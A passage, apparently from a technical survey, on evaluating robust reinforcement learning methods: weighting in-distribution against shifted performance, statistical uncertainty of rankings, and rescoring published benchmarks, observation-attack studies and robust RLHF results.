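The standard method needs tuning too, even though it has no robustness setting. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tuned ten algorithms that learn from recorded data. On the 49 datasets used for this comparison, IQL ranked below BCQ with published settings and above it after tuning. In continuous control, most of the improvement came in the first 25 to 50 of about 200 trials, but the algorithms' ranking took longer to settle. These experiments did not involve robust training, but a robust method usually has more settings to tune, so its ranking is unlikely to settle sooner.

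"The same amount of training" can mean steps or computing time. Chen and colleagues trained SAC for one million steps and PPO for two million, but on one task PPO took half as many hours. They trained ATLA for about five million steps, following its published configuration, so its lead over PPO may come partly from longer training.

### Validation shifts and test shifts

New seeds are not enough if the evaluator tunes and tests under the same shifts. A designer who knows that the test includes a torso 40 per cent heavier than normal can widen the randomisation range to cover it, and S then measures how well the method was prepared for a known test.

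If the user knows which conditions will occur and how often, the evaluator can draw the validation and test conditions separately from that distribution. If the user is concerned about unexpected changes, the test should include a kind of change that is missing from the validation set. For example, an evaluator could tune with lighter and heavier torsos, then test with more extreme masses and with delayed motor commands. Scoring the masses and delays separately would show how well the chosen strength carries over to each.

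In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and language classifiers and found that rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned on the test set. But the comparison was unfair when some models were tuned on the test set and others on separate data. Their validation and test data came from the same distribution, so tuning on the test set revealed only the peculiarities of that sample. In robust reinforcement learning, tuning on the test set can also reveal what kind of shift to prepare for, and some methods can use that information better than others.

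### Selecting by training performance

An older habit is to select settings by training return alone. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested this practice in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 12 policies for each setting on five simulated tasks, then ran each policy for 20 episodes under noisy observations, noisy actions, fluctuating physics or a lasting change in physics. For each task and type of disturbance, they calculated the correlation between training return and performance under the disturbance across seven variants of PPO.

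Of the 20 correlations, 18 were negative, and the strongest was −0.946. Selecting the variant with the highest training return would therefore often have picked one of the least robust. No single correlation is strong evidence, because with seven variants a correlation must be beyond about ±0.75 to be statistically significant, and only three were. Their consistent direction is stronger evidence, although the tests are not independent because they share policies.

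The same study shows why training return is a poor substitute for I. On Walker2d, PPO's training return was 3,129 without action noise and 2,695 with it, a difference of 434. When Zhao and colleagues tested both sets of policies without noise, the returns were 3,679 and 3,597, a difference of 82. Most of the gap in training return came from measuring the second set with noise.

Newer results show the same pattern. In the multi-agent experiment described above, selecting by nominal return would choose a radius of 0, which gives a shifted return of 0.037. The number of training steps also has to be selected. In Zhao and colleagues' Walker2d experiment, training return and performance under disturbance first rose together, but the policies overfitted as training continued. If one method keeps its best saved version and the others keep their last, as in RobustRLlib, the first has an extra chance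 to score well by luck.

### The standard error of the weighted score

I and S come from the same trained policies, so their errors are related. A run that ends with a clumsy gait may score badly in both conditions, while a run that ends with a cautious gait may have a low I and a high S. Let σ_I and σ_S be the standard deviations of the two scores between runs, and σ_IS their covariance. With n independent runs, the variance of the average weighted score is

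Var(W) = [(1 − w)²σ_I² + w²σ_S² + 2w(1 − w)σ_IS] / n.

Suppose w = 0.3, n = 10, σ_I = 6 and σ_S = 10. The standard error of W is 2.0 if the correlation between I and S is 0.5, and 1.2 if it is −0.5. Leaving out the covariance term gives 1.6 in both cases. The simplest way to include it is to calculate W for each run, then divide the standard deviation of those values by √n.

The bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty of more complicated scores. The evaluator draws n runs at random with replacement, keeps each run's results in all conditions together, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the recalculated scores gives an interval. Chen and colleagues use 10,000 repetitions and reuse each draw of runs across all the shifts of a task. Adding the reference conditions to the same draw would give an interval for W.

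The units to resample are the training runs rather than the test episodes, because all the episodes from one run test the same policy. Suppose the true mean scores of five runs have a standard deviation of 10, and episode scores within each run have a standard deviation of 20. With 20 episodes per run, the standard error of the overall average is 4.9. Treating the 100 episodes as independent would give 2.2. Testing the same five policies on more episodes cannot reduce the standard error below about 4.5.

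Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few runs. For a single task with normally distributed scores, a bootstrap interval from five runs is only about 63 per cent as wide as the usual t-interval, and one from three runs is about 37 per cent as wide. Averaging over many tasks reduces the problem.

### The difference between two methods

A ranking depends on the difference between two methods, so that difference needs its own interval. For independently trained methods, its standard error is

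√(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of W between runs. Suppose a robust method leads by 4 points at w = 0.3, with standard deviations of 6.3 and 5.0 and ten runs of each method. The 95 per cent interval for its lead runs from −1.3 to 9.3, so the order is uncertain. With 40 runs of each, the same lead would have an interval from 1.5 to 6.5.

If each robust run continues from the same partly trained policy as a standard run, as in Mandal and colleagues' Pendulum experiment, the evaluator should resample the pairs. Otherwise the evaluator should resample the two methods' runs separately, as Chen and colleagues do. Their results also depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Under shift, methods that use generative models led the pool of standard methods by 9.8 points (interval 7.9 to 11.7), but led the standard algorithm they were built on by only 2.5 (interval −0.3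 to 4.9).

These intervals account for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets and ranked the algorithms on each. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both summary scores in 25 per cent of subsets of ten datasets and in 15 per cent of subsets of twenty.

### Why the switching weight can be unstable

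The switching weight c/(c + g) is a ratio, so small errors have a large effect when cost and gain are both close to zero. Its approximate standard error is

√[g²Var(c) + c²Var(g) − 2cg·Cov(c, g)] / (c + g)².

For methods A and B, c = 10 and g = 25. If c and g have independent standard errors of 2, the switching weight is 0.286 with a standard error of 0.04. If c were 1 and g were 2.5, with the same standard errors, the switching weight would still be 0.286, but the formula would give a standard error of 0.44. An error that large covers most of the scale, and the formula's approximation is no longer reliable.

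The method that performs better in distribution can also change from one bootstrap sample to the next, as can the method that performs better under shift. In some samples, one method may lead at every weight. In others, the robust method may perform better in distribution but worse under shift, so it leads below the switching weight instead of above it. Averaging the switching weights would mix these cases.

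It is safer to calculate the interval for the difference in W at each weight from 0 to 1. If B scores 10 lower than A in distribution and 25 higher under shift, A is clearly better at weights below about 0.19 and B at weights above about 0.37, but their order is uncertain in between. If those differences are 1 and 2.5, the order is uncertain at every weight.

### Why the minimum comes out too low

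When S is the minimum over several test conditions, noise lowers it on average, because the lowest score is often one that came out too low by chance. Suppose a method's true score is 60 in each of ten conditions, and the measured scores have independent errors with a standard error of 5. The expected minimum is 52.3, about 7.7 points too low. The bias would be 2.8 points with two conditions and 9.3 with twenty.

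The bias is smaller if errors are positively correlated across conditions, as they usually are when the same policies are tested in every condition. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 7.7 to 5.4 points. The bias nearly disappears if one condition is much worse than the others. A method with fewer runs has noisier scores and so a larger bias, which can make it look less robust than an equally good method with more runs. Ordinary bootstrap resampling doesn't remove the bias, because taking the minimum of each resample adds more bias.

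One correction is to choose the worst condition with one sample and score it with another. With ten runs, the evaluator uses the first five to choose the condition and the other five to score it, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. In the example, this gives 60 on average, because bad luck in one half does not carry over to the other.

The split estimate is, if anything, too high on average, because the condition picked using the first half may not really be the worst. The plain minimum is too low on average, so reporting both gives a rough idea of where the true value lies.

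This correction estimates the method's average score in its worst condition. A user who will deploy one particular policy needs that policy's score in its own worst condition, and should split the policy's test episodes rather than the training runs.

### Robust averages and rare failures

A few unusual runs can dominate an average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends the interquartile mean (IQM), which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The IQM varies less than the mean when there are few runs, but it can hide the failures that robust training is meant to prevent.

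Suppose method G scores 80 under shift in 17 of 20 runs and 0 in the other three, while method H scores 75 in every run.

| Summary of the shifted scores | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68 | **75** |
| IQM | **80** | 75 |
| Share of runs above 50 | 85% | **100%** |
| Average shortfall from 80 (lower is better) | 12 | **5** |

The IQM ranks G first because it discards all three failures. Pooling scores from different conditions can also cause the IQM to discard failures. If a robot always falls on a slippery floor, and the slippery floor is one of eight equally frequent tests, the falls make up 12.5 per cent of the scores and the IQM drops them all.

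The IQM of the weighted scores can also differ from the weighted average of the separate IQMs. Suppose w = 0.5 and four runs have in-distribution scores of 90, 90, 90 and 50 and, in the same order, shifted scores of 20, 60, 60 and 60. The separate IQMs are 90 and 60, and their weighted average is 75. The runs' weighted scores are 55, 75, 75 and 55, and their IQM is 65. An evaluator who wants an IQM should calculate W for each run before taking the IQM, and shouldn't use the formula for the switching weight, which assumes ordinary averages.

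A performance profile shows the share of runs that score above each possible threshold. G's profile stays at 85 per cent from 0 up to 80, which makes the 15 per cent of runs that failed visible. A profile can also reveal that training has two typical outcomes. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), the hopper learned a smaller but more robust gait as the robustness setting rose, and at high settings each run reached one of two outcomes by chance, so an average would describe neither.

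A profile of runs still misses failures that are rare within each run. If every policy scores 80 in 98 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest, every run averages about 78 and the profile looks excellent. A profile of single episodes would show the failures but not when in an episode they begin, which is one reason *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* recommends tracking performance over time while the agent acts.

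No summary can show a failure that never occurred in the tests. If 5 per cent of training runs produce a policy that fails under distribution shift, there is a 77 per cent chance of seeing no failures in five runs and a 36 per cent chance of seeing none in twenty. Even twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

### Reporting checklist

- **Conditions:** list the reference conditions, validation shifts and test shifts, and say which of them each method met in training. Wibowo and colleagues advise limiting any claim of robustness to the conditions tested.
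- **Score:** give the anchors of the scale, the summary used for S, and the weight with the reasons for it.
- **Strength:** plot I and S for every strength tried, and mark the selected one.
- **Tuning:** state the settings searched, the number of trials, the selection rule and the tuning seeds for every method, including the standard one.
- **Training:** state the steps and computing time per run, and whether the score comes from the last saved version or the best.
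- **Runs:** give the number of new training runs and of test episodes per run, and publish each run's score in every condition.
- **Uncertainty:** give an interval for the difference in W at the declared weight, and the range of weights at which the order is uncertain.
- **Minimum:** if S is a minimum, give the number of conditions, the plain minimum and the split estimate.
- **Failures:** count the failed runs and failed episodes separately for each shift, including any that a robust average leaves out.

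## How published methods rank at different weights

Ranking published methods at a chosen weight requires each method's in-distribution performance (I) and its performance under shift (S), but few studies report both. Some report only results under shift, and others report two scores measured under shift that could be mistaken for I and S.

### RobustRLlib

In RobustRLlib, released in October 2026, Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on walking robots, robot arms, mazes and vehicles. They trained each algorithm with five seeds and tested the policies in 220 perturbed conditions. Half of the conditions were for online algorithms, which learn by interacting with a simulator, and half were for offline algorithms, which learn from recorded data.

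The robust algorithms led the standard ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest of four shift levels and 5.1 at the most severe. These leads don't show how much performance robustness sacrifices in the nominal conditions, because even the mildest level is a shift. For the walking robots, it is a 10 per cent change in the physics. The benchmark also tested every algorithm in the nominal conditions, but those scores appear only in graphs.

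The robust algorithms lead by more at the mildest level of shift than at the most severe, but they could still trail with no shift. A standard policy could be excellent at exactly nominal physics and get much worse within the first 10 per cent, which would produce the same two leads.

The two groups also use different base algorithms, so Chen and colleagues compare each robust method with its own base algorithm where they can, which is possible for ten of the fourteen. The table gives average leads under shift in points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

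| What the robust methods change | Lead over their own base algorithms | Lead over the average standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule (online) | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Simulator (online) | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Learning rule (offline) | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Recorded data (offline) | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
| Data from a generative model (offline) | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

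The intervals support a gain for both online groups, though ATLA's longer training may explain some of it. They also support a gain for the offline methods with a changed learning rule, but only one of those methods had a matching base algorithm. The only method in the fourth row with a matching base algorithm did no better than that algorithm.

A robust method has the higher weighted score if its drop in in-distribution score is smaller than its gain under shift times w/(1 − w), where w is the weight on performance under shift. The methods that change the simulator gain 6.6 points under shift, so the drop must be below 6.6 points at w = 0.5 and below 0.73 points at w = 0.1. A user who chooses a low w would therefore need in-distribution scores accurate to a fraction of a point to compare the methods.

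Rankings also depend on the type of task. Algorithms that can reuse old experience generally did better on the walking robots, while those that learn only from their latest attempts did better in one of the mazes and in car racing. For a user with one kind of robot, the results on similar tasks are a better first guide than the overall average.

### The drawer task

RobustRLlib also includes a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer. An episode succeeds if the drawer opens by more than 30 centimetres, and stays within the safety budget if the penalties for violating the arm's joint limits total less than 20. Chen and colleagues tested each method in fourteen conditions outside the randomised training ranges, such as a heavier cabinet, a stiffer drawer or a longer delay before commands reach the motors.

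DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO both reached 99.6 per cent performance, but DR-PPO kept 0 per cent of its episodes within the safety budget and SPiDR-PPO kept 84 per cent. If an episode counts only when the drawer opens and the arm stays within the budget, DR-PPO scores 0 and SPiDR-PPO about 84.

Each method had only three training runs, with 128 episodes per condition, but the difference in safety is too large to be chance variation between runs. An average of 84 per cent over three runs means that at least about 52 per cent of episodes stayed within the budget in even the worst run, because the other two cannot exceed 100. DR-PPO's runs must all have been close to zero.

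The difference arises because only SPiDR-PPO trained with a limit on the joint penalties. Both methods trained in randomised simulators with the same number of interactions. The test therefore shows that a performance score alone can hide safety violations, but not that SPiDR-PPO learns better in general. Similarly, on a simulated humanoid, the two policies with the highest returns survived only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed commands.

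The drawer scores leave out the two control conditions, so they give no in-distribution cost either.

### RRLS and the missing nominal score

The older benchmark *RRLS* tested five methods on simulated robots whose friction and body masses varied over a grid. It reports two scores for each method, the average over the grid and the worst case. These are not I and S, because both come from the same uncertainty set and neither is the score in the nominal environment.

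The table shows averages over five robots. Each column is scaled so that TD3, the standard method, scores 0 and M2TD3, which trains against an adversary that picks the physical parameters, scores 1.

| Method | Average over the grid | Worst case over the grid |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

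Domain randomisation and M2TD3 both beat TD3 by a wide margin in the first column, but that column does not measure I for TD3. TD3 trained only in the reference environment, so nearly all of the grid is a shift for it, while the same grid covers the training distribution for domain randomisation. The column therefore doesn't show whether robust training lowers in-distribution performance, and TD3 might still be the best of the five in the reference environment.

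The grid can even exclude the nominal environment. The hopper's torso mass is 3.53 by default, but its range in the benchmark's three-parameter set is 0.1 to 3.0, so an average over that set leaves out the nominal hopper.

The same mistake makes the switching weight misleading. Domain randomisation leads M2TD3 by 0.68 in the average column and trails it by 0.48 in the worst-case column, so the formula gives 0.68/1.16, or 0.59. This is a weight between average and worst-case performance, not between reference and shifted conditions. The two columns also use different units, because one unit in each column is the distance between TD3 and M2TD3 in that column. The weight would change if both columns used the same anchors.

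*RRLS* warns that high variance often prevents firm conclusions. On the humanoid stand-up task, the worst-case scores are 1.0 ± 3.32 for M2TD3 and 0.04 ± 4.1 for domain randomisation. If the ± values are standard deviations over the ten seeds, domain randomisation's overall lead in average score is about 3.5 times its standard error, while M2TD3's overall lead in worst-case score is only about 1.4 times its standard error. In that case, the data support only domain randomisation's lead.

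### Robust-Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of more than 60 tasks in which disturbances can affect observations, actions, rewards or the environment. The HalfCheetah tests of PPO described earlier come from this benchmark. At a higher noise standard deviation of 0.15, PPO lost 89 per cent of its noise-free return when the noise affected its observations and 47 per cent when it affected its actions. These losses show how much a robust method might gain, but calculating its loss in in-distribution performance and its switching weight would require results for a robust method in the same test.

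Most of the benchmark's other experiments apply the disturbance during both training and testing. In one of them, PCRPO, a method that balances return against safety limits, did better on a two-legged walker with disturbances than without them. Gu and colleagues suggest that suitable disturbances in training may improve overall performance. However, CRPO, a similar method, quickly got worse under the same disturbances. The experiment also doesn't give in-distribution scores for the policies trained with disturbances, because they were tested with disturbances too.

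The source of the disturbance also affected PPO's return. Gu and colleagues had a large language model choose false observations for a four-legged robot, based on the robot's current state and reward. The return fell further than with random noise from the same range.

### Observation attacks on five methods

Results on observation attacks are easier to rescore because the tables usually give returns both without an attack and under several attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues established the usual protocol in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). They use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to make a finished policy fail by slightly altering what the policy observes.

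*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) gives results for PPO and three robust versions of it on Walker2d, the simulated two-legged robot:

- SA-PPO adds a smoothing penalty to PPO's training.
- RADIAL-PPO minimises an upper bound on the training loss under attack.
- WocaR-PPO trains an extra network to estimate the worst-case return of each action.

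A fifth method, ARPO, comes from *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, which uses the same six attacks and apparently the same PPO policies. ARPO trains the policy directly against the strongest adversary it can find. In the table, I is the return without an attack and S is the lowest of the six returns under attack.

| Method | I | S | Cost against PPO | Gain over PPO | Switching weight against PPO | Weights at which it comes first |
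|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,622 | 336 | – | – | – | never |
| SA-PPO | 4,875 | 997 | −253 | 661 | ahead at every weight | below 0.906 |
| WocaR-PPO | 4,226 | 1,064 | 396 | 728 | 0.352 | 0.906 to 0.912 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 2,531 | 426 | 2,091 | 90 | 0.959 | never |
| ARPO | 2,095 | 1,270 | 2,527 | 934 | 0.730 | above 0.912 |

SA-PPO beats PPO and RADIAL-PPO on both scores, so neither of them can rank first. It is the best of the five methods at any weight up to 0.906. SA-PPO shows no visible loss of return without an attack, but ARPO's return without an attack is 55 per cent lower than PPO's.

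Converting the returns to points with a common pair of anchors does not change these weights. With the Walker2d anchors from RobustRLlib, WocaR-PPO scores 14.1 points lower than SA-PPO without an attack and 1.5 points higher under the worst attack. The two methods still tie at a weight of 0.906.

Dividing each column by PPO's score gives a very different result. PPO's return under attack is so low that each point of return under attack counts almost 14 times as much relative to an in-distribution point. SA-PPO comes first only at weights below 0.413, WocaR-PPO from 0.413 to 0.429, and ARPO above that. At equal weights, the normalisation alone changes the winner from SA-PPO to ARPO. This normalisation fails on HalfCheetah and Ant because PPO's worst return is negative, and dividing by it would reverse the order of the methods.

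The ranking also depends on how S summarizes the six attacks. If S is their average, SA-PPO scores 3,650, WocaR-PPO 3,312 and PPO 2,639, while ARPO and RADIAL-PPO score below 1,750. SA-PPO then ranks first at every weight.

The order at high weights is uncertain because the worst returns of SA-PPO, WocaR-PPO and ARPO differ by at most 273, and the reported spread for ARPO's alone is ±502. It is much clearer that ARPO has a lower return than PPO without an attack, since ARPO's return is then 2,095 ± 983 and PPO's has a spread of only ±22.

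### The same methods on other robots

The next table gives I and S, in that order, for four of the methods on three other simulated robots.

| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | WocaR-PPO | ARPO | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081; 79 | 3,518; 1,286 | 3,629; 1,171 | 2,101; 1,001 | WocaR-PPO below 0.49, SA-PPO above |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048; −213 | 4,780; 1,443 | 4,723; 2,270 | 1,412; 1,079 | PPO below 0.116, WocaR-PPO above |
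| Ant | 5,381; −3,107 | 5,367; 2,355 | 4,069; 1,830 | 1,709; 1,648 | PPO below 0.003, SA-PPO above |

SA-PPO's measured scores on HalfCheetah put it in the same position as method C. It is Pareto-efficient, but at every weight either PPO or WocaR-PPO has a higher weighted average.

The best robust methods lose little or no return when there is no attack. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-PPO's return without an attack is 325 lower than PPO's, but PPO's spread is ±526, so the difference may be due to chance. Under the worst attack, WocaR-PPO's return is 2,483 higher than PPO's, which is much larger than PPO's spread of ±103. On Ant, SA-PPO's return is 14 lower than PPO's without an attack and 5,462 higher under the worst attack. The spread of PPO's return without an attack is ±1,308, so the switching weight of 0.003 is effectively zero.

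ARPO's return is 32 per cent lower than PPO's on the hopper, 72 per cent lower on HalfCheetah and 68 per cent lower on Ant. The hopper difference is uncertain because both methods have spreads of about 600, but the other two are clear. ARPO scores higher than PPO at weights above 0.52 on the hopper, 0.74 on HalfCheetah and 0.44 on Ant. When the other robust methods are included, ARPO does not rank first at any weight on these three robots. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* attributes ARPO's lower return to training that gets stuck at poor policies, and reports better results from a version that adjusts the adversary's strength.

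### Missing a strong attacker

These rankings depend on which attackers the researchers tried. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) compares several robust methods and trains the attackers with both PPO and SAC. On Walker2d without an attack, the Robust-PPO method had a return of 4,323, and ATLA-PPO had 3,948.

| Strongest attack on Walker2d | Robust-PPO | ATLA-PPO |
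|---|---|---|
| Without the attackers trained with SAC | 3,967 | 3,284 |
| With all attackers | 281 | 2,359 |

Without the SAC attackers in the tests, Robust-PPO would have won at every weight. With them, ATLA-PPO loses 375 in in-distribution performance and gains 2,078 under distribution shift, so it wins when the weight on performance under shift is above 0.153.

Using only SAC attackers would also have been risky. On the hopper, one type of attacker reduced Robust-PPO's return to 1,528 when the attacker was trained with PPO, but left it at 3,686 when the attacker was trained with SAC.

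The reported spreads only weakly support the ranking on Walker2d. The worst returns are 281 ± 898 for Robust-PPO and 2,359 ± 1,721 for ATLA-PPO. Robust-PPO's spread is three times its average, which suggests that a few of its results were far better than the rest. The loss of 375 in return without an attack is clearer, because the spreads there are only ±6 and ±84. ATLA-PPO also trained for ten million steps and Robust-PPO for five million, so the differences may not be due to the methods alone.

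Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one algorithm are often ineffective against another. A policy tested against only a few attackers can therefore look robust just because none of them is effective against it. Andam et al. tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200.

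The type of attacker can matter too. One type outputs the false observations directly, which is hard to learn when a robot has many sensors. Another chooses a harmful action, and a separate calculation then finds false observations that push the policy towards it.

Andam and colleagues report that their own method, Advis, had the highest worst-case returns in this larger test. Advis uses ordinary training episodes to estimate the return under attack, giving more weight to episodes that an attacked policy would be more likely to produce. It therefore doesn't need to train an adversary or collect extra episodes.

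Testing more attackers is more likely to expose a real weakness, but it also biases the minimum further downward. Evaluators should therefore run the strongest attacker again on new episodes.

### Robust training from human feedback

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then use reinforcement learning, usually PPO, to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

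*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) presents robust versions of reward model training, PPO and DPO. At each update, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, finds the weights that make the current model perform worst, and trains the model on the reweighted batch. A radius ρ limits the total variation distance between these weights and equal weights. Training is standard at ρ = 0, and at ρ = 1 all the weight can go to the worst example in the batch.

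The model is Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, trained on the Unified-Feedback dataset. That dataset's test set gives the in-distribution score. The shifted tests are HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. The scores below are for DPO, in per cent, and S is the plain average of the two shifted-test scores.

| Radius ρ | Unified-Feedback (I) | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | S |
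|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 65.2 |
| 0.1 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| 0.6 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 67.1 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 63.5 |

Robust training with ρ = 0.8 scored 3.5 points higher than standard training on Unified-Feedback, the in-distribution test, and also did better on both shifted tests. It ranks first at every weight above 0.03, and ρ = 1.0 ranks first below that, so standard training does not rank first at any weight.

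The reported spreads support the in-distribution gain, at 0.3 points for ρ = 0.8 and 0.02 for standard training. The 1.4-point gain on HHH Alignment is also large compared with spreads of 0.4 and 0.1. The 2.4-point gain on MT-Bench is less certain because the robust result has a spread of 1.2. It is also uncertain whether ρ = 0.8 is better than nearby radii. If S is the lower of the two shifted scores, ρ = 0.6 beats ρ = 0.8 at weights above 0.5, but this depends on a 0.6-point difference on MT-Bench.

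The improvement on Unified-Feedback probably means that standard training stopped short of its best result. The study took most training settings from earlier work and tuned them very little. Because high-loss examples tend to produce larger updates, raising ρ may have acted much like raising the learning rate. Tuning the learning rate separately for each value of ρ would test this explanation.

The results for PPO are less clear. Standard PPO scored 59.8 on Unified-Feedback and averaged 63.4 on the shifted tests. The two best robust versions scored 60.3 and 63.7 with ρ = 0.6, and 59.8 and 64.9 with ρ = 0.1. The ρ = 0.6 version ranks first when the shifted tests have a weight below 0.29, and the ρ = 0.1 version does above that. But their in-distribution scores differ by only 0.5 points, with spreads of 0.3 and 0.4, so the 0.29 threshold is unreliable. Again there is no sign that robust training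 lowers in-distribution performance, but PPO was trained on only 5,000 examples, compared with 400,000 for DPO.

### When the radius is too large

The reward models do lose a little accuracy when the radius grows to ρ = 1.0. Accuracy on Unified-Feedback was 76.5 per cent with standard training, 76.9 at ρ = 0.1 and 75.4 at ρ = 1.0. The average of the two shifted tests was 78.0, 78.5 and 77.6, respectively. By these numbers, ρ = 0.1 is better than standard training at every weight.

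These differences are probably too small to rank the methods. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović also trained reward models after removing part of the data, and list two results for the standard model, apparently with the same data and settings. The two differ by 1.2 points on Unified-Feedback, 1.4 on HHH Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench. If they come from repeated runs, chance can produce larger differences than the one between standard training and ρ = 0.1.

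A third shifted benchmark, RewardBench, tests reward models on chat, safety and reasoning. Its results come from five runs and include standard errors.

| Radius ρ | Difficult chat | Reasoning | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
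| 1.0 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

At ρ = 0.2, the overall gain of 0.6 points is about the size of its standard error. Reasoning improved by 4.6 points, about 1.9 times the standard error, while difficult chat fell by 2.5 points, about 3.5 times the standard error, so the loss is better supported than the gain. A larger model, Mistral-7B, did not improve overall. Its average was 79.3 with standard training, 77.6 at ρ = 0.1 and 78.8 at ρ = 0.2.

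At ρ = 0.4, the RewardBench average fell by 11.3 points, but the average on HHH Alignment and MT-Bench fell by only about one point. Someone who tested only on those two benchmarks would have missed most of the decline.

A single training run could also have missed it. The study gives detailed reasoning results for one run at each radius. Averaging the mathematics score and the mean programming score, as RewardBench does, gives 65.3 for standard training and 76.6 for ρ = 0.4, the highest of any radius. Over five runs, however, ρ = 0.4 averaged 52.1, almost 15 points below standard training.
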